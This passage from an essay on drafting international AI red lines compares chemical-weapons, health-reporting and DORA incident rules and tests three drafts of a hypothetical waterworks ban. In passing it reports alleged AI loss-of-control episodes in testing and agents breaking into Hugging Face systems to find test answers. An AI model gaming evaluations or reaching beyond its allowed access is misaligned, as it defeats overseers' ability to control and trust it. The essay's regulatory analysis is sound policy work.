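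The OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021) settled that using these chemicals as an aerosol is inconsistent with law enforcement. It passed by 85 votes to 10, according to the US government's *Condition 10(C) Report*. Russia voted against it. The Russian news agency TASS reported that Russia's envoy complained that the decision didn't specify which chemicals it banned. The envoy said there were about 10,000 such substances, with uses in farming, medicine and elsewhere. Russia had an obvious interest in the question, but other governments could in good faith make the same complaint about a broad AI red line.

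According to Kelle, the negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention in the 1980s were mainly trying to prevent chemical warfare between states, and the text does not mention terrorists. Within three months of the attacks of September 2001, member states set up a working group on chemical terrorism without needing to amend the treaty. Kelle still wants them to reaffirm that the ban extends beyond war, because repeated chemical assassinations could weaken it. So members may need to restate a ban's scope even when the text is broad.

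An AI red line could use this structure, with a general ban and a list of systems that inspectors check most closely. But it could not rely on intent in the same way. Nobody in the waterworks case meant to kill anyone, so a ban on AI systems "intended to cause harm" would not cover the disaster that led to it.

### Reporting the first case

The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, require governments to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of assessing even a single case of smallpox, wild polio, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza. By the time an infectious disease has killed many people, it is too late to contain the outbreak.

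Gomez and colleagues, who conducted the stress test of AI incidents, propose using such a rule only when there is little time to intervene, a high chance of severe and irreversible harm without action, and no single party that can see both the danger and the damage. The theft of model weights seems to fit, because a developer that discovers it may never learn of the resulting harm.

SARS is on the list because of the 2003 outbreak, which spread to more than two dozen countries while governments were revising the Regulations. The older version by then covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. A list of four diseases would still have been narrow, so the revised Regulations also contain a general test. A government must notify the WHO if an event meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual or unexpected, it might spread internationally, or it might lead to restrictions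 on travel or trade.

That test mattered in December 2019, when doctors in Wuhan began seeing patients with pneumonia of unknown cause. The disease wasn't on the list, since nobody had identified the virus, but it was plainly unusual and serious. Even so, the WHO first learned of the outbreak from a notice on the Wuhan health commission's website rather than from a formal notification. Governments have reasons to delay notification, because other countries may close their borders in response. AI companies have similar reasons, because they may lose customers and investors, who can leave faster than a government can impose a travel ban.

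First-case reporting also requires people to recognise a case. A laboratory can confirm smallpox, but there is no equivalent test for "loss of control". California alleges that OpenAI had more than 80 such episodes in testing. If every major developer has had as many, regulators would receive hundreds of reports and could easily overlook the one that mattered.

### Adding incidents together

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) deals with computer failures at banks, insurers and other financial firms. Firms must report major incidents, and European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) contains an aggregation clause. Smaller incidents count as one major incident if all of these are true:

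- they happened at least twice within six months;
- they have the same apparent root cause;
- together, they meet the criteria for a major incident.

Suppose a bank with two million customers has a payment app that fails in March and again in June. Each failure affects 60,000 customers and costs the bank €60,000. The thresholds are 100,000 customers (or 10% of those using the service) and €100,000, so neither failure reaches them. If both failures had the same cause, they count together as 120,000 customers and €120,000. That passes two thresholds, which is enough to make it a major incident if the service is critical. The clause does not settle what happens if the same 60,000 customers were affected both times.

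The European Commission justified the clause on the grounds that repeated small incidents with one cause can indicate serious weaknesses in how a firm manages risk. This is a better reason than the combined size of the incidents alone. A firm that lets the same fault recur is probably doing something wrong, while two unrelated accidents may be bad luck.

Whether incidents count together also depends on what "root cause" means. Forty hospital incidents would count together if one faulty update caused them all. If the model misread decimal points in one hospital and confused two drugs in another, the developer could argue that these were different causes, and a regulator could answer that the cause was an unreliable model. Both descriptions might be true. Gomez and colleagues try to reduce the uncertainty by recognising three kinds of shared cause: a technical fault, a capability of the model,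 and the context in which people use it.

The length of the window matters as well. In the waterworks example with 200 deaths over five years, about 20 people die in any six months. A threshold of 50 deaths would therefore miss the whole series, even with DORA's clause. The window would have to be at least 15 months to catch it. But a very long window would catch too much, since almost any large hospital network will eventually make ten fatal mistakes.

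Aggregation is also a lot of work. Firms have to check for recurring incidents every month, though DORA exempts the smallest firms from this clause. DORA's reporting rules have applied only since January 2025, and the early evidence on them is mixed. The European Supervisory Authorities' *ESAs 2025 report on major ICT related incidents* (2026) called for significantly better and more comparable data. About 15% of the major incidents that firms reported in 2025 still had no final report by the cutoff date, according to the law firm Pillsbury. *DORA Incident Reporting* (2025), from the banking trade association AFME, criticizes the rules for their operational burden and unintended consequences. Banks would probably complain about any reporting duty, but the supervisors' criticism of the data suggests the system isn't yet working well.

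DORA also shows that a rule can combine methods. Malicious, unauthorised access to a firm's critical systems always counts as a major incident, whatever the damage. If Hugging Face had been a bank, the July break-in would very likely have qualified, although OpenAI's lawyers might have asked whether "malicious", a word suited to human intruders, described agents looking for test answers.

### Watching the rate of harm

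Some harm is continuous, so it can't be counted as separate incidents. Banks lose money to fraud every day. They compare their losses with a normal level and react when losses exceed an agreed tolerance, rather than treating each stolen card as an emergency. The Bank of England similarly requires firms to decide in advance how much disruption to an important service would be intolerable. Gomez and colleagues want AI regulators to use this approach for harms such as distress caused by chatbots.

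A simple version raises an alarm when the number of cases in a period, N, is well above the normal number, B:

N > B + 2√B

If cases occur independently, chance alone makes the total vary by about √B, so this alarm ignores most ordinary variation. Suppose a hospital network normally has 1,000 deaths a year, and an AI system that sets doses adds 30. The alarm would sound at about 1,063 deaths, so 1,030 would not set it off. Adding up the years helps because chance variations partly cancel out. After n years, the system has caused 30n extra deaths, and the alarm level is 2√(1,000n) above normal. The deaths pass that level after about four and a half years, when the system has killed more than 130 people.

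Regulators could do better by measuring something closer to the fault, and what they count can matter more than the threshold they choose. If the network normally has 400 serious dosing errors a year and the AI system adds 100, the same calculation shows that regulators could detect the change in about two months.

More sensitive alarms also go off by chance more often. An alarm set at this level would do so in about 2.3% of checks. If regulators checked 200 hospital networks every month, they would investigate about 55 false alarms a year.

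A moving baseline can also miss a gradual rise in harm. If regulators compared each month with the one before and reacted only to a jump of 10%, harm could grow by 2% a month and double in about three years without any reaction. Comparing each month with a fixed baseline prevents this, but regulators then have to decide which year counts as normal, which is difficult for chatbots because there may never have been a normal year.

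Another obstacle is that OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures on possible harm to users measure different things, so regulators can't compare or add them. Gomez and colleagues recommend agreeing on categories of harm first, then monitoring continuously, and only then setting tolerances. Otherwise each developer will in effect choose its own baseline. They also warn that recorded AI incidents are still too few to reveal trends, and that developers hold most of the useful data.

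This method is more useful as grounds for an investigation, because it does not produce a red line by itself. A tolerance implies that some harm is acceptable, or at least expected, and a high rate does not prove wrongdoing.

### Naming what does not matter

The Chemical Weapons Convention covers toxic chemicals "regardless of their origin or of their method of production", whether they come from facilities, munitions or anywhere else. Without this wording, a lawyer might have argued that a toxin made in a laboratory was different from a natural one such as ricin, which comes from castor beans. Smith's corrections of specific false beliefs about kidnapping worked in much the same way.

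To avoid copying the founding incident, drafters can change one of its facts at a time. Would the ban's purpose still apply if the pumps had survived but 60 people had still died? If so, the clause should state that physical damage is not required. Drafters may still overlook a fact, and a court might infer that any fact not listed as unnecessary is required, so the clause should describe its list as examples.

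Scheduled review is meant to catch what the drafters missed. Article 112 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the European Commission to assess every year whether the list of banned practices needs changing. The Commission can't change the bans itself, because that takes a new law from the Parliament and the Council. This protects companies from sudden changes, but it also means a review can easily lead to no change.

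The history of chemical weapons gives reason to doubt that regular reviews are enough to keep a definition current. Members of the Convention hold a review conference about every five years, and the OPCW's scientific advisers mentioned the reports about novichoks in 2012, but governments did not change the schedules until the Salisbury poisoning prompted them to act. The OPCW decision on aerosols at least keeps the scientific work going between crises, because it requires the advisers to report on relevant developments before every review conference.

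### The waterworks ban in three versions

Suppose the governments that met after the waterworks disaster had considered three drafts. The purpose is still to protect people from AI systems that disable the services they need to survive.

**The version copied from one incident** reads: "No state shall operate an AI system that, in a single event, physically damages essential infrastructure and kills 50 or more people."

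**The vague version:** Nobody shall use AI in a way that disrupts or endangers essential services.

**The built version:**

1. No state, company or person may operate an AI system that makes an essential service fail or become unsafe, if this kills or seriously injures ten or more people, or would have done so without emergency help.
2. An essential service is any service people need to stay alive. Examples are water, power and medical care, but a service need not resemble these.
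3. It does not matter, for example, whether anything physically breaks or whether the harm is sudden.
4. Failures within two years that have the same apparent root cause count as one.
5. Operators must report the first time an AI system running an essential service escapes their control, within 24 hours and even if nobody is hurt.
6. Operators must publish their rate of serious errors every month. An abnormal rise above a fixed baseline starts an investigation but is not itself a breach.
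7. Governments must review the text every three years.

The drafts then face five cases:

- **The original.** A state's system wrecks the pumps and 60 people die overnight.
- **A private operator.** A company's system does exactly the same.
- **Many small failures.** A state's system wears out pumps in 200 towns over five years, and one person dies in each.
- **Slow harm without physical damage.** A state's system sets slightly wrong doses in a hospital network and causes 30 extra deaths a year.
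- **A harmless outage.** A company's system cuts off one district's water for two hours at night. The local hospital switches to its own tank, and nobody is hurt.

| Case | Copied version | Vague version | Built version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Private operator | Wrongly left out | Covered | Covered |
| Many small failures | Wrongly left out | Covered | Covered after the tenth death, about three months in |
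| Slow harm, nothing broken | Wrongly left out | Disputed | Covered, but possibly hard to prove for years |
| Harmless outage | Rightly left out | Wrongly included | Rightly left out |

The copied version misses three cases it should cover and wrongly includes none. The vague version does well on the serious cases, although the hospital's operator could argue that a service treating patients every day was neither disrupted nor endangered. Its main fault is that a two-hour outage would breach a rule that is supposed to have no exceptions. Water companies often have outages, so governments would either punish trivial failures or pick which ones to pursue.

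The built version includes the words "without emergency help" because of the second waterworks, where crews brought clean water in time and only three people died. But those words could wrongly bring in the harmless outage. Somebody might have died in that outage if the hospital had had no tank, and a prosecutor could call the tank emergency help. The drafters would need to add that the phrase means action people take after a failure begins, not backups already in place.

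The built version's good results are weaker evidence than they seem, because its drafters knew the five cases in advance. This is the overfitting that Rachlinski described, with five incidents instead of one. A fairer test would use cases from people who had not seen the draft, and it is easy to think of a case the draft gets wrong. Suppose an AI system that sets doses prevents 100 deaths a year but causes 12 through one recurring error. The hospital is safer with the system, yet using it breaches the red line. The drafters could exempt systems that prevent more deaths than they cause, but then every operator accused of a breach would produce a study to show that its system qualified.

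The built version also has seven clauses, and governments could refuse to sign because of any one of them. A threshold of ten deaths is as arbitrary as one of 50 and just as hard to test for beforehand, so the engineer at the water company gets less warning from the ban than she might want.

One way to avoid this is to ban conduct instead of results. Participants at the Athens Roundtable discussed a line under which AI could recommend actions in critical infrastructure but never carry them out without human intervention. An inspector could check what a water company's AI was permitted to do before anyone was hurt, and the line wouldn't depend on a death toll. But it would also forbid a program that safely adjusts water pressure every few seconds, and The Future Society notes that governments may resist limits that slow the modernisation of their infrastructure. The line might not have prevented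 the original disaster either, because a tired operator who approved 400 recommendations a night, including the one that wrecked the pumps, would have complied with it.
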